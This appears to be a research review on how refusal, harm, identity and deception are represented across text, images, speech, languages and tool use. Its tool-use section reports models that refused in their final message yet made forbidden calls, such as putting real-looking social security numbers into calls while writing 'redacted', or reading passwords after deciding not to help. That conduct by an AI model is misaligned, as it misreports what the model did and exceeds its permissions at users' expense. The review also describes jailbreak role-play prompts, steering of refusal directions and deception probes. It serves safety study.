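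Here $h$ is the activation for a picture and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the separation score can range from −2 to 2.

In the three models the researchers examined this way, the score was low for the original activations, and close to zero in Gemma 3. The score rose in all three after they subtracted the average for colored images.

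A toy example shows why. Say the refusal direction is (1, 0) and every picture adds (6, 2) to the activations, whatever it shows. An unsafe picture adds a further (1, 1) and a safe one (−1, 1), giving totals of (7, 3) and (5, 3). Their cosines with the refusal direction are 0.92 and 0.86, so the separation score is only 0.06. Subtracting (6, 2) leaves (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with cosines of 0.71 and −0.71, and the score rises to 1.41. The unsafe picture was two units further along the refusal direction both before and after the subtraction, but the large common component had made the two angles nearly equal, which kept the first score low.

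The researchers next used the direction to strengthen refusal, steering only when a picture's corrected activation leaned toward refusing. They asked five models to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures, with these refusal rates:

| Model | Unsafe pictures, before | Unsafe pictures, after | Safe pictures, before | Safe pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
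| Molmo2 | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The subtraction was essential in some models. Without it, the same steering made Molmo2 refuse 97% of unsafe pictures and 99% of safe ones. Eight colored images worked nearly as well as 128. The method also raised refusals of unsafe videos, from 29% to 88% in Qwen3-VL but only from 5% to 12% in InternVL3.5.

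The intervention also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of questions about images from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues counted any refusal to caption an unsafe picture as a success, although writing such a caption is often harmless. Their results show that a direction from text can pick out unsafe pictures and make models refuse them, but not that the models refused in the right cases.

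Before steering, activations for safe pictures already leaned strongly toward refusal, yet the models refused almost none of them. So a picture's position along this direction can't be the only thing that determines whether a model refuses. The common component explains why uncorrected steering led to so many wrong refusals, but it doesn't explain why the models captioned unsafe pictures without steering. They probably did so because the harm in the pictures produced too weak a signal, or because the readout didn't respond to it.

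### How both studies can be right

Li and colleagues looked for what a model relies on when it refuses, while D'Incà and colleagues looked for something they could strengthen to make a model refuse more often. A model's activations for pictures could contain a usable signal of harm that the model makes little use of. Steering with that signal would then reveal much more than switching it off.

A signal can also be spread across many neurons and still line up with the text direction. If harm in a picture changes thousands of neurons slightly, a search that tests neurons one at a time would find few or none that matter much. But a direction adds up small contributions from many neurons, so unsafe pictures could still score higher on it than safe ones.

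The tasks also differed. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89% of the time when Li and colleagues asked it for the steps of a harmful activity shown in a picture, but only 14% of the time when D'Incà and colleagues asked it to caption unsafe pictures. The two studies used different pictures and counted refusals differently, but the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Refusal may depend more on the text in one task than in the other.

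Both sets of results are consistent with a model that has one main pathway to refusal, which it learned from text and which images activate only weakly. Researchers could test this by restoring refusals with the method of D'Incà and colleagues, then switching off the text neurons that Li and colleagues found. The restored refusals would disappear if they depended on the text pathway and remain if steering had produced them by another route.

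### Recognizing harm and refusing

The requests that D'Incà and colleagues compared differed both in harmfulness and in whether the model refused them, so the direction they found could represent either or a mixture. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the signal for harmfulness appears at the last token of the user's request, and the signal for refusal at the last token of the whole input. The two positions differ because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the request.

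In 19 of the 22 combinations of model and reasoning mode that Zhang and colleagues tested, the image came after the typed request. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so whatever the model had represented about harm while processing the request was the same with and without the image. The image still changed how often many of the models refused, so it must have acted after that point.

In one model, the researchers measured how the white image changed the activations and added that change to requests with no image. The model then refused 21 more requests out of 100. When they removed the same change from requests that did have an image, it refused 17 fewer. A random change of the same size had neither effect. This is good evidence of an offset in at least one model.

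Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a text model for English and Indian languages. The direction for harm was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages (average cosine 0.90), but it was almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied refusal (cosine at most 0.10).

The harm direction still influenced refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step as the model wrote its answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. The angle between two directions therefore can't show whether recognizing harm causes a refusal, because one direction can lead to the other even when they are at right angles. Kompella and Mahajan tested adding the direction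 at every step in only one model, which writes out its reasoning, so other models may work differently.

### The same gap between languages

Languages are a useful comparison because all the input is text, so an image encoder or projector can't cause differences in refusal. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common online, such as English and Chinese, but 43.9% in less common ones, such as Yoruba and Khmer.

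The researchers derived a harm direction from the common languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most cases, it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones well. But harmful requests scored lower than they did in the common languages, so fewer reached the level that usually led to refusal. One or two examples of each kind of request in a given language were often enough to set a better threshold for a classifier based on these scores.

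This looks like an offset, but a weaker signal would also lower the scores of harmful requests. In Kompella and Mahajan's model, harmful and harmless requests were only about 60 to 67% as far apart in the Indian languages as in English, so the signal was weaker in those languages, and there may also be an offset.

Aziz and colleagues then used the classifier to decide when to strengthen refusal. In the less common languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 34 to 54.5 points. In Gemma, 94% of the harmful requests that still got through were ones the classifier had mistaken for harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled 68% of them as harmful, but the model answered them even after steering. A better threshold would help with most of Gemma's remaining failures, but fixing most of Qwen's would require changing how the model responds to requests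 already identified as harmful.

### Speech

Speech consists of words, like typed text, but reaches the model through a separate encoder, as pictures do. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested five models that attach a speech encoder to a language model that already refuses harmful text. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and had a synthetic voice read them aloud. They measured how strongly each model favored openings such as "I'm sorry" over ones such as "Sure".

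In Qwen2.5-Omni, this preference for refusing depended heavily on a direction inside the language model and hardly at all on the directions tested where speech enters it. A direction derived only from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one derived from speech. The speech direction had 73% as much effect on typed requests as the text direction did. The model's refusal of harmful speech seems to come mostly from what its language model learned from text.

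The model may have transcribed each recording and then treated the words like typed ones. Foo and Lee reworded some of the spoken requests and still found 75% of the effect, so the match doesn't depend entirely on shared wording, but a model can transcribe a reworded request just as easily. A photograph has no such transcript, so we can infer little about pictures from this result, and less about sounds such as a scream.

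Foo and Lee also found that the direction partly reflected how requests were phrased. They had written the harmless requests from templates, and when they derived the direction using naturally worded ones instead, its effect fell to about a quarter of its original size. They also found that the direction could separate harmful from harmless requests well and still have little effect on refusal. At one early layer the separation was almost perfect, but the direction had about one seventieth as much effect on the preference for refusing as it did at a later layer.

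### Harm that needs both text and picture

In many of these tests, either the text or the picture was harmful by itself. Harm can also come from combining a harmless-looking question with a picture that changes its meaning. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of safe behavior in such cases cross-modal safety drift. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the words revealed the harm, but to 53.3% when the picture did.

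In 37% of the 200 unsafe Qwen3-VL-8B responses that the researchers read, the model seemed to have missed the dangerous thing in the picture. For example, it gave general advice on getting a message across under pressure without mentioning that the woman in the photograph was holding a gun. In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous thing but missed its implications.

The second figure depends on what counts as unsafe. In one of their examples, a user asks how to swap parts of a "mechanical item" that turns out to be a firearm. The model identifies it and begins with advice to treat it as loaded, which some people would consider a reasonable answer. In a clearer example, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", and the model writes a cheerful invitation even though the picture suggests that the friend may be unable to use both hands.

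Xiao and colleagues then compared openly harmful questions with harmless-sounding versions that had the same picture and intent. In the two models they examined, the activations for the two versions were close along an axis meant to capture meaning but far apart along one for refusal. This suggests that refusal depended heavily on harmful words, even when the model otherwise represented the two requests similarly.

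The researchers also derived a direction from the difference between harmful typed requests that a model refused and harmful combinations of text and pictures that it answered. They refined it with 300 harmful combinations and 217 harmless examples, then added it to the model's activations. On a separate test in which the text and the picture each looked harmless, unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model wasn't just refusing everything. The result doesn't show that text training carries over by itself, because the researchers also used harmful combinations to derive and refine the direction.

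*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tested a purer version, in which a harmless picture and a harmless caption became harmful only together. Models reliably identified what was in each but failed to connect them. Changing the detail that made a pair harmful or harmless had little effect on their judgments. This could happen even in a model with one concept of harm for text and pictures, because the model has to infer the harm rather than recognize it in either half, as in the earlier example of the planned burglary.

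### Failures of concept, offset and readout

The clearest failure of concept is when models do not connect a harmless picture with a harmless caption. The models perceived both halves, so neither better perception nor a different threshold would supply the missing inference. Many of the cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B described something dangerous but missed what it implied are probably failures of concept too. Overlooking the gun was probably a failure of perception.

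The effect of a white image is the clearest example of an offset, at least in models where refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise and fall together. The common component that D'Incà and colleagues subtracted is also an offset, but it mainly interfered with their steering. Gemma 3 still captioned 57% of the unsafe pictures after the correction and steering, so an offset can't fully explain what happens with pictures. The lower scores in less common languages probably come from both an offset and a weaker signal.

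The best evidence for a failure of readout comes from text. Even after steering, Qwen kept answering harmful requests in less common languages, although a classifier could identify them as harmful from Qwen's activations. Models that can use tools often show a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing. With pictures, a model can give the same unsafe answer because its readout ignores a good signal or because the signal is too weak to reach the readout. Steering compensates for either fault, so its success doesn't show which one a model has. Retraining the readout on pictures would help distinguish them.

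## Studies of deception and of persons across modalities

Researchers have tested concepts of persons and of deception across modalities much less than they have tested harm. Most of the work on persons tests whether a model that has learned facts about someone by name can use them when given only a photograph. Very little of it tests whether the model still treats the person in the photograph as someone who can be wronged. Nearly all the work on deception uses only text.

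### Neurons that respond to a person

Surgeons sometimes put electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can use the electrodes to record single neurons. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, responded to very different pictures of the same person. Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes one that responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 other pictures. Some concept cells also respond to names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of one that fired for three pictures of the television host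 Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name.

Most neurons that respond to a person's face do not respond this broadly. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed six patients three photographs of each person, the written name and the spoken name, 30 times each. They found 47 cases in which a neuron responded to a particular person. The neuron responded consistently to the photographs in 77% of these cases, but it also responded to both forms of the name in only 28%. When a neuron responded to both a photograph and the written name, the strength of the two responses differed reliably in 35% of comparisons, compared with 20% for two photographs.

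Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found a similar proportion. Of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the written name. They chose their test items by looking for neurons that responded to pictures, so they could easily have missed neurons that respond only to names.

It is also unclear whether each of these neurons stands for only one person. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston neuron responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, but not to a picture of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, found that 33 of 61 concept neurons responded to other pictures when the patient had to compare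 them with the neuron's usual subject. These recordings show what the neurons respond to but not what would happen without them. The patients had also had years to learn which names went with which famous faces, so concept cells are not evidence that names and faces are linked before such learning.

In a language model, researchers can change a neuron's activity and measure the effect. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that responded consistently to one of 200 well-known people, places or other entities. When they multiplied the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This intervention is more drastic than switching a neuron off, but the damage was very specific. It worked for 131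 of the 200 entities, and the effects were weaker in other models.

They also replaced the name in a question with an X and activated the entity's neuron at that position. For 63.3% of the questions the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was then among its five most likely next tokens, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The neurons they checked mostly stayed the same when they misspelled a name or wrote it in another language.

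Yona and colleagues tested only text. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, was built on a version of the same language model, so someone could show it a photograph of Obama, check whether the same neuron becomes active, and then suppress the neuron to see whether the model loses its knowledge of the man in the picture. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found features for people, such as the scientist Rosalind Franklin, that responded to images as well as names.

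### What a model knows by name and by photograph

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked models about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brands. They showed the model a picture, asked who or what it was, and kept only the items it named correctly. They then asked the same factual question using either the name or the picture, for example who Robin Williams's spouse was, or who the spouse of the man in the picture was. A model that could name him from the picture and knew whom he had married had the information to answer both questions.

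All five models still did worse with pictures, by 4 to 18 percentage points overall. For celebrities the gap was 10 to 20 points:

| Model | Celebrities it could name | Correct, given the name | Correct, given the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 294 | 54.3% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 128 | 37.9% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 136 | 45.4% | 30.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 415 | 74.2% | 56.4% |
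| Qwen2-VL | 1,240 | 54.4% | 41.8% |

Qwen2-VL had the smallest overall gap, partly because it did better on paintings when it could see them. Pictures sometimes helped with people too, since a French football shirt is a good clue to the language a player speaks. A common mistake was to answer a question about someone's spouse or parent with the name of the person in the picture. In these cases the model had recognized the person but didn't go on to identify the relative.

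Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a larger gap for foods, landmarks, everyday objects and handwritten digits. Accuracy averaged 84.7% with the name and 42.05% with only the picture. They kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly when given both, which probably raised accuracy with the name more than with the picture. But that selection is unlikely to explain all of a gap that size, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to people.

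### Where the link fails

Cohen and colleagues used patching to find out at which layers LLaVA-1.5-7B identifies the subject of a picture. They ran the model on one picture, copied its activations at the image's positions, and put them into a run on another picture. When they did this at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the subject of the copied picture, so it could be shown LeBron James and name the Spotify logo. The swap stopped working at around layer 20. By then, information about the subject's identity had apparently moved to the positions of the question's words. They suggest that the model then has too few layers left to look up a fact.

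Their own results count against this as a full explanation. Within the first five layers of the two LLaVA-MORE models, the image positions already carried enough information to identify some subjects. The models were more accurate about these subjects, but the gap between names and pictures was no smaller, at about 18 points in both models compared with 15 and 17 for subjects they identified later.

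Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, propose that the problem is which layers remain, rather than how many. Language models look up many facts in their early layers, at the position of the name. If the person in a picture becomes identifiable only in the middle layers, those early layers have already run. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes at the positions of the question and found little information there about the subject of the picture until the middle-to-late layers in three LLaVA models. This fits Cohen's results if the identity is present early at the image positions but reaches the question positions late.

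They then patched the original language model's early-layer output for the written name into the LLaVA models as those models processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers that the LLaVA models had got wrong and the language model had got right, compared with 16% when the patch was made at a random position. The late lookup is therefore part of the cause, though most of the errors remained. Some may have remained because of the method, since training on pictures had also changed the language model inside LLaVA.

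Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models and found that 11 were less accurate with pictures than with names. Accuracy fell from 30% to 19% in LLaVA-1.5-7B but only from 77% to 73% in GPT-4o, and it did not fall in two Gemma 3 models. In all five natively multimodal models, the two accuracies were within 4 points of each other. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was adapted from a language model and trained heavily on images, did better with pictures than that language model did with names. Its smaller version, like Gemma 3, used the early layers for both pictures and names. The gap therefore seems to depend on how much the shared layers have learned from images, and it can nearly close.

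Letting the model reason in writing also helped. Pixtral-12B's score rose from 36% to 48% with pictures and from 41% to 45% with names. Once the model has written the name, it can recall the facts as it would for any typed question. But it then relies on a written step to connect the picture to what it knows, much as Pierre had to be told that Londres was London.

The newest result suggests that many remaining failures have little to do with pictures. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 questions. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. Naming the subject helped surprisingly little, given that the model could identify only 35% and 47% of the subjects from their photographs. Most of the time, it did not know the answer either way.

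### Declining to identify someone

Developers often train models not to identify real people from photographs, so a model may refuse to name someone it can recognize. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) describes a model that refused to identify a person in a photograph and offered to discuss the costume and setting instead. A researcher who counted this refusal as a wrong answer would mistake a trained policy for a missing link between the photograph and the model's concept of the person.

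Asking the model why it declined does not help much, because a model can give a plausible explanation of its own behavior whether or not the explanation is accurate. *MMPB* (2025) quotes a plausible explanation in which GPT-4o attributes its "Unknown" answers to safety rules rather than to a lack of ability.

*MultiPriv* (2025) scores refusals separately from wrong answers, which is the least a study should do. Cohen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by keeping only people the model had named, although a model could still name someone and then refuse to discuss their marriage. Comparing people with landmarks is a further check, because privacy rules don't cover landmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on landmarks fell from 50.2% with names to 28.0% with pictures, a slightly larger drop than for celebrities, so refusals can't be the main reason it did worse with pictures.

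None of these checks shows whether a model that declines to name a person has recognized them internally. To find out, researchers could train a probe for identity on photographs of people the model will name, such as historical figures, and test whether the probe detects similar information when the model declines.

### Moral judgments of the same case in words and pictures

Knowing whom someone married is different from recognizing that they can be hurt or cheated. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models recognize this. The researchers generated moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice some people to save others, and presented each to six models in three ways. In the text version, the model read a description. In the image version, it saw a scene in the style of a video game,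 with the description written in the picture. In the caption version, it first described the scene and copied out the writing, then decided based on what it had written. The models had to answer yes or no to whether they would act.

With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when that meant sacrificing ten people to save one, and about 60% when it meant sacrificing one to save ten. With images, it acted 30 to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. With text, the models also strongly preferred saving humans to saving animals (about 0.9 on the researchers' scale of preference) and children to adults. With images, nearly all these preferences shrank toward zero. Results for the caption version were mostly closer to those for text.

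All six models copied the text from those images with at least 95% accuracy, so misreading cannot explain the result about numbers. On another set of images, GPT-4o-mini scored only 67%, partly because refusals counted as errors, so its results there are harder to interpret.

Much of the effect in LLaVA-1.6-34B may be a tendency to say yes, since it acted about 10% of the time with text and almost always with images. A model that always says yes will show no sensitivity to numbers and no preference for humans, even if it represents people just as it did before. This would be an offset, and Yang and colleagues could test for it by also asking whether the model should refrain from acting. But LLaMA's answers were far from always yes, so it had lost some of its ability to tell the cases apart. A general tendency to say yes also would not explain why personal gain began to make acting more likely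 (in LLaVA, its effect went from −0.17 with text to +0.46 with images).

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that images amplify bias is less secure. In a set of trolley problems, the characters' race, sex and profession accounted for 58% of the explained influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions with captions and 95% with images. Because these figures are shares of a total, the share for characters would rise if the model stopped responding to the number of people at stake, even if the characters' influence had not increased.

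The text and image versions of each dilemma are matched unusually well, but the image version still presents the case in words. The experiment therefore shows that the same sentences can lead to different judgments when they appear in a picture, but not what a model would do if it had to recognize visually that someone was in danger. The experiment also compared only the models' answers, without the kind of intervention on activations that researchers have used to study harm.

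Other tests of moral judgment use pictures but don't present the same case in text. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) uses 2,566 pairs of images and text, labeled by whether the wrong is mainly in the image or the text, but the two groups contain different cases. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) splits each case between a scene and a character's words, so neither contains the whole case. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated how acceptable an action was and marked whether they had relied on the text, the image or both. Those labels could help researchers choose cases that people can judge from a picture alone.

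The missing experiment on persons would combine knowledge of an individual with a reason to protect them. Researchers could take the earlier case of Maria, who is hiding from her ex-husband, and add Ruth, who is not hiding from anyone. They would teach the model both women's faces with harmless captioned pictures, then show it a new photograph of each woman and ask where she was standing, without naming her. A model that protects only Maria has connected what it read about her with her face. A model that refuses in both cases is probably following a general rule about photographs of people. One that answers in both may have failed to recognize Maria, which the researchers could check by asking for her name.

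### Probes trained on lies

Researchers who study deception in language models often train probes on honest and dishonest answers. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple lies and tested them on more realistic deceptive behavior. The probes detected most of it. This transfer is useful because a probe that had learned only to detect false sentences should do badly when a model misleads in another way. But the training examples and the tests were both in text.

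*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares several kinds of probe to find out how complicated the internal signal is. The simplest calculates

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the direction the probe has learned, $b$ sets the threshold, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. A second probe takes the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activation as its direction, much as researchers do for harm. Another method trains a probe, removes the direction it found, and trains a new one on what is left. If the later probes still work, then deception does not lie along a single direction.

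Researchers could apply the same method across modalities by removing every direction that separates typed lies from honest text, then testing whether a probe could still detect lies about pictures. If it could, the model would have some signal of deception that the text probes had missed.

### Deception and pictures

Some tests described as measuring deception test whether a user can fool the model, rather than whether the model deceives. In *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models 1,000 questions with misleading content, such as references to objects that were not in the picture. How easily a model is fooled doesn't determine whether it is honest.

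The survey *AI Deception* (2025) says that standard tests of deception in multimodal models were lacking. It distinguishes deception from hallucination, meaning errors caused by limited ability. This distinction is hard to apply to pictures. If a model says that a damaged car is intact, it may be lying or it may not have seen the dent. The survey also counts it as deception when a robot's language component reports following instructions while its movements depart from them. That could be deception, but the two components could also disagree without any intent to mislead.

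The most suggestive evidence comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, first published in 2024. Templeton and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from the model. One feature responded both to backdoors in computer code (hidden ways into a program) and to pictures of hidden cameras. The researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text, so they had not fitted this feature to pictures. The code and the pictures look nothing alike, and their similarity is fairly abstract.

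However, the feature may represent concealment or spying rather than deception, because both examples involve a concealed device that gives someone secret access. Such a feature might stay inactive for a genuine photograph attached to a false insurance claim, where nothing in the picture is hidden. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly can be misleading, because a feature may usually be active for something only loosely related. A few striking matches are also easier to find among millions of features than in a small set. And a response to a picture of a hidden camera does not show that the feature would affect how the model acts on the picture.

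This is much less evidence than there is for harm. For deception, the missing experiment would keep the words the same, change the picture, and check what the model can see in it. A model could write "The car has no damage" to a buyer in three situations: the photograph shows an intact car, it shows a dent that the model can describe when asked neutrally, or it shows a dent that the model cannot find. If the model has an incentive to make the sale, only the second is a lie. A probe trained on text-only lies should respond only to that case. Researchers could then steer along the probe's direction and see whether the model starts to mention the dent.

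## Matched tests of what models say and what they do

Researchers can test whether a model's concept of harm governs its actions as well as its words by giving it the same request twice, once when it can only reply in prose and once when it also has tools that could carry out the request. If the wording and everything else stay the same, only the form of the output should differ. If the model refuses in chat but makes the harmful tool call when it has tools, its refusal has not carried over from words to actions.

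Gupta and colleagues call their measure of this failure conditioned divergence. It takes the requests a model refuses in chat and counts how many lead to an unsafe call with tools:

$$\Delta = \frac{N(\text{refuses in chat and makes an unsafe call with tools})}{N(\text{refuses in chat})}$$

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and refuses 80 of them in chat. When given tools, it makes an unsafe call on 20 of those 80. Its conditioned divergence is 20/80, or 25%, because the measure excludes the 20 requests it answered in chat.

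It helps to look at those 20 separately. If the model makes an unsafe call on 10 of them, or 50%, the requests it refused in chat were half as likely to lead to an unsafe call, and some of its refusal may have carried over to its tool use. If the rate is 25% for both groups, its answer in chat doesn't predict what it will do with tools. A low divergence can also mislead, because a model that never calls tools scores zero whether or not it recognizes harm.

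### Refusing and acting in the same run

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They gave the models mock tools for work in drug trials, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. They made some harmful requests plainly and used tricks in others, such as telling the model to play an "evil confidant" who ignores the rules.

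Gupta and colleagues describe Cartagena and Teixeira's study as a comparison of chat with tool use, but its main measure compares what a model wrote with the tool calls it made in the same run. The models always had tools, and Cartagena and Teixeira looked for runs in which a model made a forbidden call and also refused in its final message.

With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21 to 33%. When the models were instructed to check that each action was authorized, the rates rose to between 38 and 95%. Even then, the six models both refused and made a forbidden call in a total of 219 runs. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap between what it said and what it did. When encouraged to use tools freely, it refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. For Claude, the figure was 7%.

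Some of these refusals may have been reactions to what a tool returned. That explanation is less convincing for runs in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text but put real-looking social security numbers into its calls, since it already had the private details when it wrote the call. It also doesn't fit a run in which Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it in its written reasoning. Claude decided not to help, then tried to read four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the system's own access controls would stop anything improper. A rough keyword search classified 87% of Claude's unsafe runs as ones in which it acknowledged a risk and then acted. In these cases, Claude seems to have recognized the harm but wrongly relied on another safeguard to prevent it.

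Claude's much better overall record is hard to interpret. With neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude did better mainly because it avoided tools. But a model may make no call because it recognizes that a request is harmful, so excluding runs without calls also excludes those successes.

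Harmless requests can help separate caution from a general reluctance to use tools. The seven models in *Before Retrieval Begins* fetched a web page for 8 to 90% of harmful requests, but for 95 to 100% of requests to summarize the same page. They could use the tool, so the lower rates reflected something about the harmful requests. However, not fetching the page did not always prevent a harmful answer. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly from what it already knew.

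### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues came closer to a matched test in October 2026. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with both tools and added pressure on the model. They used twenty fixed rules, one for each tool, to identify unsafe calls, such as those that asked for private data. The rules wrongly flagged 1.4 to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests.

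This table shows the results without added pressure. The third column is conditioned divergence, and the last column follows from the study's overall rates:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
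| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models made unsafe calls less often on the requests they had refused in chat. The rate was about half as high in Llama and Gemma, but only 10 points lower in Qwen. Some refusal may have carried over from chat, although some requests may have been more obviously harmful in every version. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, so the chat refusal rate was a poor guide to how often a model would make unsafe calls.

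Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low divergence does not show good judgment.

Pressure in the prompt raised divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) had a larger effect. Compared with neutral instructions, they lowered divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but it remained at 39% in Qwen, down from 63%. A general reminder would not have taught Gemma which requests are harmful, so it could probably already recognize most of them. But the reminder may also have made Gemma more cautious about using tools in general.

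Two of Gemma's failures depended on how software read its output. In one, a user asked it to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma refused, explained how the tool worked and asked for the patient's ID, but the log contains a call for the record of patient 12345. In the other, Gemma offered to demonstrate how it would search a restricted legal file and wrote that it would "not actually execute it", but the software recorded a call. Gemma may have meant both calls as illustrations. If so, they could still do as much damage in a real system as intended calls, but they are weak evidence that Gemma's concept of harm failed to carry over to its actions.

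### What happens to the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also scored each request along the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat. Harmful requests scored lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, while Llama showed no reliable change. In all five, a low score predicted an unsafe call. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the lower score 76 to 86% of the time.

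They then derived the same kind of direction from requests with tools. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma it was close to the chat direction, so in these models the signal seems to have become weaker without rotating much. In Command-R and Llama it was substantially rotated. Finally, they used patching to restore each request's score to its value in chat:

| Model | Cosine between chat and tool directions | Unsafe calls reversed by patching | Reversed through a safe call |
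|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 20% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 90% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 0.39 | 34% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.21 | 13% | 3% |

In most of the cases that patching reversed, the model made no call. Among the calls that patched models still made, 80 to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore affects whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Gemma's 90% comes from only about 40 unsafe cases out of 300. Llama's score had not fallen on average, so restoring it was unlikely to have much effect.

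Similarly, steering Mistral and Llama strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed about 90% of calls on harmless requests. In Mistral, gentler steering lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use.

It is also doubtful that this direction represents refusal in every model. Removing it in chat lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 33% in Command-R, from 49 to 33% in Mistral and from 71 to 59% in Llama, but raised them from 78 to 94% in Qwen and from 66 to 100% in Gemma. If refusal in Qwen and Gemma depended on the direction, removing it should have lowered refusals. Mistral is therefore the clearest case of a refusal signal that keeps its direction but weakens when the model has tools, and restoring the signal reversed only a fifth of Mistral's unsafe tool calls.

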